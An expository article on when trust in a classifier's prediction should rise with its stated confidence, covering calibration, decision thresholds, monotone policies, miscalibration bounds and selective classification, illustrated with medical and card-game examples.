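# When a rational decision maker should trust an AI prediction more as the model's stated confidence rises

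## What does it mean for trust to rise with a model's stated confidence?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as patients who will benefit from a drug and patients who will not. Most classifiers attach a number to each prediction, the model's confidence, which users treat as a guide to how much weight to give the prediction. The usual view, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) put it in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, is that people should in theory rely on the model where its confidence is high and on their own judgment where it is low. Some researchers build this view into their software. *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, a computer simulation of physicians working with an AI, includes a version in which a simulated physician's trust rises with the AI's confidence, and every type of simulated physician made better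 decisions in that version.

Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. A classifier reports a probability of 0.7 that the treatment would help, and she treats. Depending on the classifier and what else she knows, a report of 0.8 could have been a reason to treat less readily, even though it means a higher reported chance that the treatment would help. This can happen even when the classifier's probabilities are accurate in the standard statistical sense.

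### The decision and the two confidences

The set-up comes from Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. There is an outcome Y, which is 1 if the patient would benefit from the treatment and 0 if not. There is a decision, 1 for treating and 0 for not treating. And there is a utility, u(decision, outcome), which gives a value to each of the four combinations, so that u(1, 0) is the value of treating a patient who would not benefit. Two conditions keep the labels sensible:

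- u(1, 1) > u(0, 1): for a patient who would benefit, treating is better than not treating.
- u(0, 0) > u(1, 0): for a patient who would not benefit, not treating is better.

The 2023 paper also requires that a decision be worth at least as much when the outcome matches it as when it doesn't. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) requires only the two conditions.

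Under either condition, one kind of error can be worse than the other, and in medicine it usually is. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor looking at a photograph of a skin condition that is probably psoriasis but might be melanoma. Missing a melanoma wastes valuable time, so she may do well to follow up as if it were melanoma even though psoriasis is more likely. The best decision depends on whether the probability of Y = 1 is above or below the decision threshold c, the probability at which the two decisions have equal expected utility. If both errors are equally bad and both correct decisions are equally good, c is 0.5, but for the doctor it is much lower.

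The model confidence, b, is the classifier's stated probability that Y = 1. Many systems instead display a predicted label and the confidence in that label, but b determines both. If b is 0.7, the label is 1 and the confidence in it is 0.7. If b is 0.3, the label is 0 and the confidence in it is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The confidence in the label is always the larger of b and 1 − b. The phrase "the model is more confident" is therefore ambiguous, because a move from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers b but raises the confidence in the label.

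The human confidence, h, is the doctor's confidence that Y = 1, formed before she sees b. Like b, it refers to the outcome, not her skill, so a doctor who feels certain that the treatment will fail has a very low h. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez let h take only a few levels, following behavioral studies in which people's confidence fell into a few distinct steps. The levels must be ordered, but an h of 0.7 does not have to mean that the doctor is right 70% of the time.

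The set-up allows for private information, meaning features of the case that the doctor observes and the model does not. If both had exactly the same evidence and the classifier made full use of it, h would be of little interest. Private information is normal in a clinic, where, as *Doctors vs. Algorithms* notes, physicians draw on a patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease as well as on the AI's output. There is also some direct evidence for it. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) introduced a statistical test for whether experts use information that an algorithm lacks, and applied it to emergency physicians who assess patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) returned to the same patients and found suggestive evidence that the physicians had information not used in the Glasgow-Blatchford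 score, the preferred risk score in US and international guidelines. This doesn't show that no algorithm could use that information, since a model with more inputs might pick up some of what the physicians noticed.

Experimenters can also create private information on purpose. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) uses a card game in which a player sees 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guesses whether a card drawn at random from the pile is red. The 21 cards are her private information. She states her confidence h that the card is red, sees the AI's confidence b that it is red, and may then revise both her guess and her confidence. She gains a point if her final guess is right and loses one if it is wrong, which is a utility with c = 0.5.

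### Calibration

Most people who ask whether a model's confidence is any good are asking about calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives confidence b, the outcome Y = 1 occurs in a fraction b:

P(Y = 1 | model confidence = b) = b, for every b that the model states.

If the classifier outputs 0.7 for each of 100 patients, about 70 of them would benefit from the treatment. If it outputs 0.3 for each of another 100, about 30 would benefit.

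Machine-learning papers often define calibration by the model's confidence in its predicted label. Under the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. With two outcomes, this holds whenever b is calibrated, but it can also hold when b is not. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients at b = 0.7 would benefit, and 40 of the 100 at b = 0.3. The model's confidence in its label is 0.7 in both groups, and the label is right for 80 patients in the first and 60 in the second, or 70% overall. Someone who checked only the confidence in the label would find nothing wrong, though b is off by 0.1 in both groups. A doctor with a threshold needs b itself to be calibrated, because her decision depends on the probability that Y = 1, not the chance that the label is correct.

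Perfect calibration can't be achieved with finite data, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez work with a tolerance α. They allow at most a share α of the cases to be set aside, and require the observed frequency of Y = 1 among the rest to be within α of b at each stated confidence b.

Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a perfectly calibrated model can still be uninformative or wrong about individual cases. If 30% of all patients benefit, a model that reports 0.3 for everybody is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling one patient from another. In the card game, each value of b had two kinds of pile, one with a larger share of red cards than b and one with a share smaller by the same amount, and each player saw both. The AI's confidence was therefore perfectly calibrated, even though it differed from the true share of red cards in every pile.

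### Monotone policies

A decision policy is a rule that assigns a decision to whatever the decision maker has seen. If she has only b, the policy is a function π(b) with values 0 and 1. If she also has her own confidence, it is a function π(h, b). A policy is monotone if it never switches from decision 1 to decision 0 when one of the confidences rises and neither falls:

if h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′, then π(h, b) ≤ π(h′, b′).

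Suppose the doctor treats at h = 0.7 and b = 0.7. Under a monotone policy, she must also treat at (0.8, 0.8), (0.7, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.7). She may either treat or not at h = 0.6 and b = 0.9, because one confidence has gone up and the other down. A doctor can be monotone whether she gives the model very little weight or defers to it almost entirely.

The definition also covers cases in which the model predicts 0. When b falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the model becomes more confident in the label 0, and a monotone policy can only change the decision from treating to not treating, which matches the label. So on either side of 0.5, more confidence in the label never moves the decision away from it. Monotonicity in b is a slightly stronger condition, since it also rules out treating at b = 0.4 and not treating at b = 0.6.

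Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez give the condition a counterfactual reading. If a rational decision maker chose 1 at some pair of confidences, they argue, she would still have chosen 1 had both been higher, "holding everything else fixed". For example, a doctor who treats a patient when h and b are both 0.7 would also have treated that patient had both been 0.8. Real decisions also depend on other influences, such as whether the clinic is short of a drug. The formal definition represents all of these with a third input to the policy, w, and compares decisions only at the same w. A doctor who treats one patient at 0.7 and, during a shortage, turns away another at 0.8 has therefore not broken the rule.

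No one can observe this counterfactual, but it implies that the share of patients treated at a given pair of confidences, averaged over these other influences, can't fall when the confidences rise. A researcher with enough recorded decisions can check that. Whether a rational decision maker must follow a monotone policy is a separate question from the definition, and more open to dispute.

### Three things called trust

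In ordinary speech, trust is an attitude, and many studies measure it with questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish it from reliance, which is behavior, so a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. They reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found little agreement on how to measure it. Apart from attitudes, three quantities relevant to the doctor's case are called trust or reliance.

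Trust can refer to the decision itself, meaning that the doctor trusts the prediction to the extent that she acts as it suggests. Trust that rises with confidence is then a monotone policy.

One measure of trust is the change in a person's confidence after she sees b. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the average gap between participants' confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 to 3.0 on the study's scale after they saw the AI's advice. A related measure, the weight of advice, divides the change in a person's forecast by the distance between her first forecast and the recommendation. For example, someone who starts at 40, hears 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The results depend a good deal on the details of the calculation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight of advice was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI and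 0.44 for a human expert. A pooled estimate from the same kind of rounds, in which wide gaps between forecast and advice count for more, was 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. The confidence intervals of the pooled weights overlap heavily, so they don't support a firm ranking.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the probability that the decision maker follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own.

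The condition of initial disagreement matters because, when the person and the AI agree from the start, the final decision doesn't indicate whether the person relied on the AI. In *As Confidence Aligns*, participants agreed with the AI both before and after its advice in 69% of cases, moved from disagreement to agreement in 19%, and ended in disagreement in 12%. Their final decisions matched the AI's 88% of the time, but the reliance level was only about 62%, or somewhat higher if a few of the cases that ended in disagreement had begun in agreement. Zhang and colleagues report both kinds of figure and consider the one restricted to disagreements the stricter measure of trust.

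Guo and colleagues compare how much a person relies on an AI with how much a rational decision maker would rely on it given the same information. A person who relies on it more than that is over-relying, and one who relies on it less is under-relying. By the more common definition, people rely appropriately if they follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, even though they could not have known which it was when they decided.

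These quantities can move in different directions. If a doctor's threshold is 0.7 and advice raises her confidence from 0.55 to 0.65, her confidence changes slightly but her decision stays the same. The reliance level can even fall as b rises under a monotone policy. Suppose a doctor treats exactly when b is at least 0.7 and h is at least 0.3, and that on her own she would treat only when h is above 0.5. Among the patients with b = 0.7, those she would have left untreated all have h = 0.4, so she follows the model every time. Among the patients with b = 0.9, those she would have left untreated all have h = 0.1, so she overrules the model every time. Her reliance level drops from 100% to zero because the patients she would have left untreated have a lower h in the second group, even though raising b never turns a treatment into a refusal for any given h.

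For this reason, "trust" from here on means how readily the decision maker acts as the prediction suggests. The other two quantities are ways of measuring people and come up again in the discussion of the experiments.

### With and without a view of one's own

The answer depends on whether the decision maker has only b or also has h. A clerk who approves loans from a score, without seeing the applicant's file, has only b. All the cases with b = 0.7 look the same to him, and if the model is calibrated, 0.7 is the probability he needs. Hullman and colleagues describe calibration as useful when decisions rest on the predictions alone, because each person can then weigh the true risk against his own costs.

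The doctor also has her own confidence h, which can differ among the 100 patients at b = 0.7. Suppose she is doubtful about 50 of them, of whom 25 would benefit, and hopeful about the other 50, of whom 45 would benefit. Calibration guarantees the total of 70 but not how it divides between the two groups. She needs P(Y = 1 | h, b), which is 0.5 for a patient she doubts and 0.9 for one she is hopeful about. Even if the model is calibrated, one of these two probabilities can be lower at b = 0.8 than at b = 0.7.

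## When is monotone trust best if the model's confidence is the only evidence?

Suppose a screening office has to decide which patients to treat, and the only evidence it has about each patient is the model's confidence b. Y = 1 now means that the patient is ill, and decision 1 still means treating the patient. Whether the office's policy should be monotone depends on the utilities and on how often patients with each value of b are ill.

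### The decision threshold

Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | b), the share of patients with a given b who are ill. Treating one of them has an expected utility of p·u(1, 1) + (1 − p)·u(1, 0), and not treating has p·u(0, 1) + (1 − p)·u(0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives

advantage of treating = p·g1 − (1 − p)·g0,

where g1 = u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) is the gain from treating someone who is ill, and g0 = u(0, 0) − u(1, 0) is the gain from leaving a healthy person alone. If both gains are positive, treating is at least as good as not treating exactly when

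p ≥ c = g0 / (g0 + g1).

Suppose g1 = 9 and g0 = 1, so missing an ill patient is nine times as bad as treating a healthy one. Then c = 0.1. If 20% of the patients at some b are ill, treating them gains 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on the ill and loses 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 on the healthy, a net gain of 1.0 per patient. If only 5% are ill, treating them gains 0.45 and loses 0.95, so the office should leave them untreated.

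Doctors have used this rule at least since a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer, and the medical literature calls c the therapeutic threshold. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), a standard source in machine learning, Elkan points out that the four utilities affect the decision only through c. Multiplying them all by ten or adding a constant to each leaves c, and therefore the decision, unchanged.

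The advantage of treating also equals (g0 + g1)·(p − c), so the loss from a wrong decision is small when p is near c and grows as p moves away from c. In the example, the loss is 10 × |p − 0.1| per patient.

### Which utilities call for a rising rule

As p goes from 0 to 1, the advantage of treating moves in a straight line from −g0 to g1. The signs of the two gains therefore settle the shape of the best rule:

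- If both are positive, the line rises through zero at c, and the office should treat when p is at least c.
- If both are negative, the line falls through zero at c, and the office should treat when p is at most c.
- If g1 is positive and g0 negative, treating is better for everyone, ill or healthy.
- If g1 is negative and g0 positive, treating is worse for everyone.

Elkan calls the two positive signs "reasonableness" conditions and observes that if only one of them fails, one fixed decision is best. A fixed decision is also monotone, because it never switches. If a gain is exactly zero, some fixed decision is still as good as any other rule. So the utilities can rule out a monotone policy only when both gains are negative, a case Elkan leaves to the reader. This usually means that someone has attached the labels the wrong way round, for instance by letting Y = 1 stand for a loan default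 and decision 1 for approving the loan. Renaming the decisions fixes the problem.

The threshold rule doesn't depend on the two extra conditions in the 2023 paper by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, u(1, 1) > u(1, 0) and u(0, 0) ≥ u(0, 1). Each condition compares two outcomes under the same decision, and the office can't choose whether a patient is ill, so Corvelo Benz and colleagues could drop both conditions in 2026.

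A published set of utilities violates one of them. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, reproduce figures for colorectal cancer from Gail and Pfeiffer: −100 for missing a cancer, −11 for detecting one, −1 for a needless procedure and 0 for rightly doing nothing. Here u(1, 1) is below u(1, 0), because a patient whose cancer is detected is worse off than a healthy patient who has a needless procedure. But the gains, 89 and 1, are both positive, and the threshold is 1/90, or about 0.011.

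The other extra condition is a weak inequality so that u(0, 0) and u(0, 1) can be equal. Some researchers argue that they must be equal when the outcome is observed only after decision 1, because the utility of decision 0 then can't depend on the outcome. For example, a bank learns whether a customer repays only if it lends to him. Elkan makes a similar point against the cost table that came with a dataset on German loan applicants. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two combinations, although a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the customer is. Elkan is right about the accounting, but the mistake doesn't affect the decision. Whether the bank counts the lost profit of 1 as a cost of refusing or a benefit of lending, g1 is 1 and g0 is 5, so it should lend when the probability of repayment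 is at least 5/6.

### What the data must look like

So far the rule is monotone in p, but what the office sees is b. The function that gives p for each b is the calibration curve. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that the best of all rules that use only b is to look up p on this curve and treat if it is at least c. That rule may or may not be monotone in b. Take a model that states four levels of confidence:

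| Model confidence b | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The share falls as confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. With c = 0.1, the office should still treat at 0.4 and above, so a monotone policy is best. With c = 0.25, it should treat at 0.4, not treat at 0.6, and treat again at 0.8, so no monotone policy is best.

For a single utility function with positive gains, a monotone policy is best if the calibration curve crosses c at most once, and from below. Where the curve touches c, both decisions are equally good. For a monotone policy to be best under every such utility function, the model must meet the stricter condition that P(Y = 1 | b) never falls as b rises. If it fell between two levels of b, a decision maker with a threshold between the two probabilities should treat at the lower b but not at the higher one.

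The size of the dip determines how much a monotone policy loses. With gains of 3 and 1, which give c = 0.25, the office can either treat at 0.6 as well or stop treating at 0.4. Either choice loses 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per patient at the level it gets wrong, compared with a gain of 1.8 per patient at 0.8.

One way to check the stricter condition is to plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows, for every threshold on a score, the share of ill patients above it against the share of healthy patients above it. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that P(Y = 1 | score) never falls as the score rises if and only if this curve is concave, meaning that it gets no steeper from left to right, as the threshold falls. The slope at a given score equals how common that score is among ill patients divided by how common it is among healthy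 patients, and a higher ratio means a higher probability of illness.

The condition can fail in ordinary cases. In a common statistical model, scores follow one bell curve among the ill and another among the healthy. Gneiting and Vogel note that the ROC curve is concave in this model only if the two bell curves are equally wide. If scores vary more among the ill, both very low and very high scores come mostly from ill people. For example, a body temperature far below normal is also a bad sign, so a higher temperature doesn't always mean a sicker patient. A model that turned such a score into a probability without changing the order of the patients would have the same fault.

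Gneiting and Vogel quote Pesce and colleagues, who wrote in 2010 that using a score with a non-concave curve directly "must be considered irrational". That seems too strong for an office with one fixed c, which can use the score with a simple threshold if the curve crosses c only once. It is a fair warning to anyone who publishes a score for users with many different thresholds.

ROC curves drawn from samples are usually not concave, though chance alone can produce small dips in the rate of positives as the score rises. In a toy example of Gneiting and Vogel's with twelve cases, the one case with the second-lowest score is positive, and the two cases with the third-lowest score are both negative. Three cases are weak evidence of a real dip. The usual remedy, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, merges neighboring scores that are out of order and gives the merged group its average rate.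 In the toy example, it merges the second, third and fourth scores, where two of six cases are positive, and assigns them all 1/3. The resulting rates never fall as the score rises, but the algorithm may smooth over a real dip.

### Calibration is sufficient but not necessary

If a model is calibrated, P(Y = 1 | b) equals b, so it rises with b, and the office should treat when b is at least c. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) state the classical result in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*: whatever the utilities, acting on calibrated forecasts as if they were correct is the best policy among those that use only the forecasts.

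But the argument for a monotone policy depends only on the order of the probabilities. Suppose a model is overconfident, so that when it states probability b, the true share of ill patients is 0.25 + 0.5·b. At b = 0.9 only 70% are ill, and at b = 0.1 30% are. Every stated probability other than 0.5 is too extreme, but they are all in the right order. An office with c = 0.6 should treat when 0.25 + 0.5·b ≥ 0.6, which means b ≥ 0.7. The best policy is still monotone, with its threshold moved from 0.6 to 0.7. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold removes all the loss from miscalibration whenever the calibration curve never falls.

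With the same model and c = 0.1, the office should treat everybody, because a quarter of the patients are ill even at b = 0. An office that took the model's numbers at face value would turn away a patient with b = 0.04, whose true probability is 0.27, and lose 10 × 0.17 = 1.7. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the general pattern in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, a study of risk scores for starting patients on cholesterol-lowering statins. The right threshold on the score is the point where the calibration curve crosses c, and if a steadily rising curve never crosses c, the best policy is to treat everyone or no one.

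Elkan had recommended moving the threshold for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that treat the features of a case as independent evidence. These classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank cases correctly, so he advised finding a suitable threshold by experiment. This saves no work over recalibrating the model. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, both methods require estimating the calibrated probabilities, and recalibration also works when the curve has dips.

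A guarantee weaker than calibration can also justify treating when b ≥ c. Decision calibration requires the stated probabilities to be right only on average within each group of cases that gets the same decision. For the office, this means that the average b among patients at or above c matches the share of them who are ill, and likewise among patients below c. Kiyani and colleagues show that treating when b ≥ c is then the best policy in the worst case. Under the guarantee, the policy's average utility equals the value calculated from the stated probabilities, whatever the true calibration curve. The guarantee also allows for the case where all the stated probabilities are correct, and in that case no other policy would do better. The true curve may still contain dips, and an office that knew where they were could do better with a policy that isn't monotone.

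### Confidence in a "healthy" label and in an "ill" label

Now suppose the office sees a label and the model's confidence in it instead of b. With a calibrated model and c = 0.1, the office should treat whenever b is at least 0.1. All patients labeled "ill" have b above 0.5, so it should always follow that label. It should follow the label "healthy" only when b is below 0.1, which means the confidence is above 0.9. So the office should follow an "ill" label with confidence 0.55 but not a "healthy" label with confidence 0.85.

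Trust is monotone within each label here, as it is under any monotone policy, but not across the two labels. Using a single confidence threshold for both does badly. If the office followed labels only when their confidence was above 0.9 and otherwise did the opposite, it would leave a patient with b = 0.8 untreated and lose 7 in expectation. If it followed every label, it would leave a patient with b = 0.4 untreated and lose 3 in expectation. When c is above 0.5, the office should always follow "healthy" but follow "ill" only when its confidence is at least c.

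When c is exactly 0.5, an office with a calibrated model should follow every label, however low its confidence, so the stated confidence doesn't affect the decision. Without other evidence, the confidence is useful only when one error is worse than the other or the model is miscalibrated.

The difference between labels also matters when checking the data condition. Suppose there are 100 patients at each of four levels of b, and that 5 are ill at b = 0.1, 50 at 0.4, 70 at 0.6 and 65 at 0.9. Labels with confidence 0.6 (b = 0.4 or 0.6) are right for 50 + 70 = 120 of 200 patients, and labels with confidence 0.9 (b = 0.1 or 0.9) are right for 95 + 65 = 160 of 200. Accuracy rises with confidence from 60% to 80%, but the share of patients who are ill falls from 70% at b = 0.6 to 65% at b = 0.9. A decision maker with c = 0.68 should therefore treat at b = 0.6 but not at b = 0.9.

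### Deciding with only a bound on the miscalibration

In practice the office may not know the calibration curve. The model may come from another hospital, with only an assurance that its probabilities are off by at most α. Rothblum and Yona ask what threshold the office should use then. In their example c = 0.05, so treating an ill patient gains 19 times as much as treating a healthy one loses. Suppose a patient has b = 0.04. If the model is calibrated, the office should not treat her. If the model might underestimate her risk, the office may regret not treating her, but if it lowers the threshold and treats her, it may regret that instead.

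They define regret as the difference in utility between the chosen threshold and the best one in hindsight, and look for the threshold with the smallest regret in the worst case, over all populations and all models that respect the bound. When α limits the error at every level of b (the maximum calibration error), the answer is:

- treat everyone if c is at most α/2;
- use the threshold 2c − α if c is between α/2 and α;
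- use c itself if c is between α and 1 − α.

When c is near the top of the scale, the threshold instead rises above c as the possible error grows, until it is best to treat no one. For the office with c = 0.1, a possible error of 0.05 leaves the threshold at 0.1, an error of 0.15 lowers it to 0.05, and an error of 0.2 or more means treating everybody. In the earlier example, where c = 0.05, the office should treat the patient at 0.04 if the error may be as large as 0.08, because the threshold is then 2 × 0.05 − 0.08 = 0.02.

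The adjustment appears only near the ends of the scale because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.15, an untreated patient just under the old threshold might have a true probability of 0.25, for a loss of 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. The loss from treating a patient by mistake is at most 10 × 0.1 = 1, even if her true probability is 0. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduces the worst-case loss for untreated patients to 1 as well.

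Rothblum and Yona compare only rules with a fixed threshold, so they assume a monotone policy, but for the maximum error it is easy to derive one. At each b, the true probability lies between b − α and b + α, cut off at 0 and 1. Treating when the midpoint of this range is at least c minimizes the worst-case regret. The midpoint never falls as b rises, so this policy is monotone, and setting the midpoint equal to c gives their thresholds. The true curve may well have dips within the bound, but an office that doesn't know where they are has no reason to depart from a monotone policy.

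When the bound applies only to the average error over all patients (the expected calibration error), the threshold moves faster. For c below α, it is 1 + α − α/c, or the lowest level on the model's scale if that is higher. With c = 0.1 and α = 0.11, the threshold is 0.01, compared with 0.09 under the same bound on the maximum error. The average error can be small even when the error for a few patients is large, so the office has more to guard against.

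Rothblum and Yona tested the thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, using a model that predicted death within six months. The model was fairly well calibrated, and adjusting for its average error improved decisions slightly. Adjusting for its maximum error often made decisions worse. The largest errors were at high predicted risks, where there were few patients, but the adjustment also overrode useful predictions at low risks. The adjustment helped when they trained the model on few cases, but a large α did more harm than good when they trained it on many. The adjustment most clearly helped patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, for whom the model was much less well calibrated. At some thresholds, using the model on these patients was worse than having no model, and an adjustment with α = 0.2 practically eliminated this harm. These results come from one dataset,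 and they suggest that the method's benefit depends on how good the guess at α is. *Decision-Making Under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2023), the published version of the paper, focuses on groups for whom a model is less well calibrated, and starts from a bound on the miscalibration within each demographic group.

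## Does the accuracy of real models rise with their stated confidence?

A monotone policy is best at every decision threshold only if the share of cases with Y = 1 never falls as b rises. Researchers seldom publish how that share changes with b for real models. They usually publish how often a model's answers are right at different levels of confidence. This evidence is plentiful but weaker, because accuracy can rise with confidence while the share with Y = 1 dips. In most of the models tested, accuracy rises with confidence on average, but it can still fall within particular groups of cases. Many language models also report nearly the same high confidence for every answer.

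### Accuracy at a level and accuracy above a cut-off

Suppose a model labels 400 scans, 100 at each of four levels of confidence:

| Confidence in the label | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at this level | 50% | 75% | 70% | 95% |
| Accuracy at this level or above | 72.5% | 80% | 82.5% | 95% |

The last row shows selective accuracy, which is a system's accuracy when it answers only the cases where its confidence reaches a cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases it answers.

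If accuracy at each level never falls as confidence rises, selective accuracy can't fall either, because raising the cut-off removes the least accurate cases from the average. But selective accuracy can rise throughout even if accuracy falls from one level to the next. In the table, accuracy drops from 75% to 70% between 0.7 and 0.8, but selective accuracy keeps rising because 75% is below the 82.5% average of the levels above it. A hospital choosing a cut-off for an automatic system needs the selective accuracy in the last row, while a doctor looking at one scan with confidence 0.8 needs the accuracy at that level, in the row above.

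Many studies report only the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as one half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The table's AUROC is about 0.70 despite the dip, so a good AUROC doesn't prove that accuracy rises at every confidence level.

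### When selective accuracy moves in one direction

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, worked out when selective accuracy rises or falls all the way. They use the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. For two labels, they put confidence on a scale where 0 corresponds to a stated probability of 0.5 and 1 to about 0.88. A system with cut-off τ answers the cases with margins of at least τ, which it gets right, and those with margins of −τ or less, which it gets wrong. So

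selective accuracy at τ = (share of margins ≥ τ) / (share of margins ≥ τ + share of margins ≤ −τ).

Their theorem covers margins that are "left-log-concave" and distributed symmetrically around their mean. Under these conditions, selective accuracy rises throughout as the cut-off rises if the model is right at least half the time without abstaining, and falls throughout if it is right less often.

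A distribution is left-log-concave if the logarithm of its cumulative distribution is concave to the left of the mean. As a point moves toward the mean in equal steps, the share of cases below it grows by a smaller percentage each time. A bell curve has this property, and so does an even spread. For example, if margins are spread evenly between −1 and 3, their mean is 1. The share below −0.5 is 12.5%, below 0 it is 25%, below 0.5 it is 37.5% and below 1 it is 50%, so the share grows by 100%, then 50%, then 33%.

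The property matters because a higher cut-off removes both right and wrong answers, and selective accuracy rises if it removes a larger percentage of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. When the mean is above zero, the wrong answers are further out in their tail of the distribution, where each increase in the cut-off removes a larger percentage. In the even spread from −1 to 3, selective accuracy is 75% without a cut-off, 83% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 100% at 1. In the mirror image, from −3 to 1, it falls from 25% to 17% to 0% at the same cut-offs.

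The theorem applies only to selective accuracy. Suppose half the cases come from a group whose margins follow a bell curve centred on −1, and half from a group whose margins follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Jones and colleagues prove that such a mixture is left-log-concave. The model is right in 58% of all cases, and its selective accuracy rises to 67% at a cut-off of 1 and 96% at a cut-off of 3. But its accuracy among cases with the same confidence is 50% at 0, 21% at 1 and 88% at 3. In the first group alone, selective accuracy falls from 16% with no cut-off to 4% at a cut-off of 1.

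### Groups in which confidence misleads

The experiments in the same paper used image and text classifiers that are now several generations old. Jones and colleagues chose five datasets with a known spurious correlation, a feature that often occurs with the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means. They divided each dataset into groups by label and feature, and tracked the accuracy of the lowest-accuracy group as the confidence cut-off rose.

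| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy of the worst group as the cut-off rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair in photos | gender | fell |
| Waterbirds | water bird or land bird | background | mixed |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung in X-rays | support device | mixed |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | mention of Christianity | mixed |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another | negation words | rose slowly |

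Average accuracy rose with the model's confidence on all five datasets, so checking only the average would not have revealed a problem. On CelebA, the worst group was typically blond men, who made up 1,387 of 162,770 training photos. The model was right on fewer than half of that group's photos, and it was wrong more often when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, when the model went from answering every example to answering only the half of all examples it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. Abstaining helped both groups but widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20.

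Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a network reading the X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who are still waiting for treatment. Its confidence depends on the same spurious correlation as its prediction, so it can make these errors with high confidence.

Jones and colleagues then trained models to minimize the loss of whichever group had the highest loss (group DRO). This made accuracy without abstention much more similar across groups, and the worst group's accuracy rose with the cut-off on every dataset. Two other MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy at high cut-offs, but 17 of the 20 most confident examples that the researchers inspected in those groups had wrong labels. Group DRO can only be used when each training example's group is known, which is often not the case.

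The CelebA experiment shows that confident errors can be concentrated in one kind of case, but whether a user should adjust for that depends on what she can observe. The groups depend partly on the correct answer, which she doesn't know. She can see that a photo shows a man, but she would need his true hair color to place him in the worst group. Among all the men, most of whom aren't blond, a confident "not blond" may well be right more often than a hesitant one, so the experiment doesn't imply that she should trust the model less on photos of men when it is more confident.

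### Ranking error

A model whose average accuracy rises with confidence may still rank its cases badly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a real system with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If a model is right 75% of the time, the ideal one makes no errors until it answers more than 75% of cases. The selective classification gap is the difference between the two systems' accuracy on the cases they answer, when both answer the same share. Rabanser and Papernot bound this gap by the sum of five terms: unpredictability in the outcomes, the limits of the model, ranking error, sampling noise, and a remainder for imperfect training and changes in the data.

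Ranking error is the part due to answering the wrong cases. At coverage c, it is

For a given share c of cases, the gap is the model's average chance of being right on the share c where it is most likely to be right, minus its average chance of being right on the share c where its confidence is highest.

Suppose that all scans at the same confidence level in the table of 400 are equally likely to be labeled correctly. The 200 scans most likely to be labeled correctly are those at 0.7 and 0.9, with an accuracy of 85%. The 200 with the highest confidence are those at 0.8 and 0.9, with an accuracy of 82.5%, so the ranking error at 50% coverage is 2.5 points. At 25% and 75% coverage the error is zero, because the dip doesn't change which scans the system answers.

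Requiring zero ranking error at every coverage is stricter than requiring accuracy to rise with confidence. Suppose that among scans given a confidence of 0.7, some predictions are certain to be right and others have a 50% chance. The model has failed to separate them, so it has some ranking error even if accuracy rises from each confidence level to the next.

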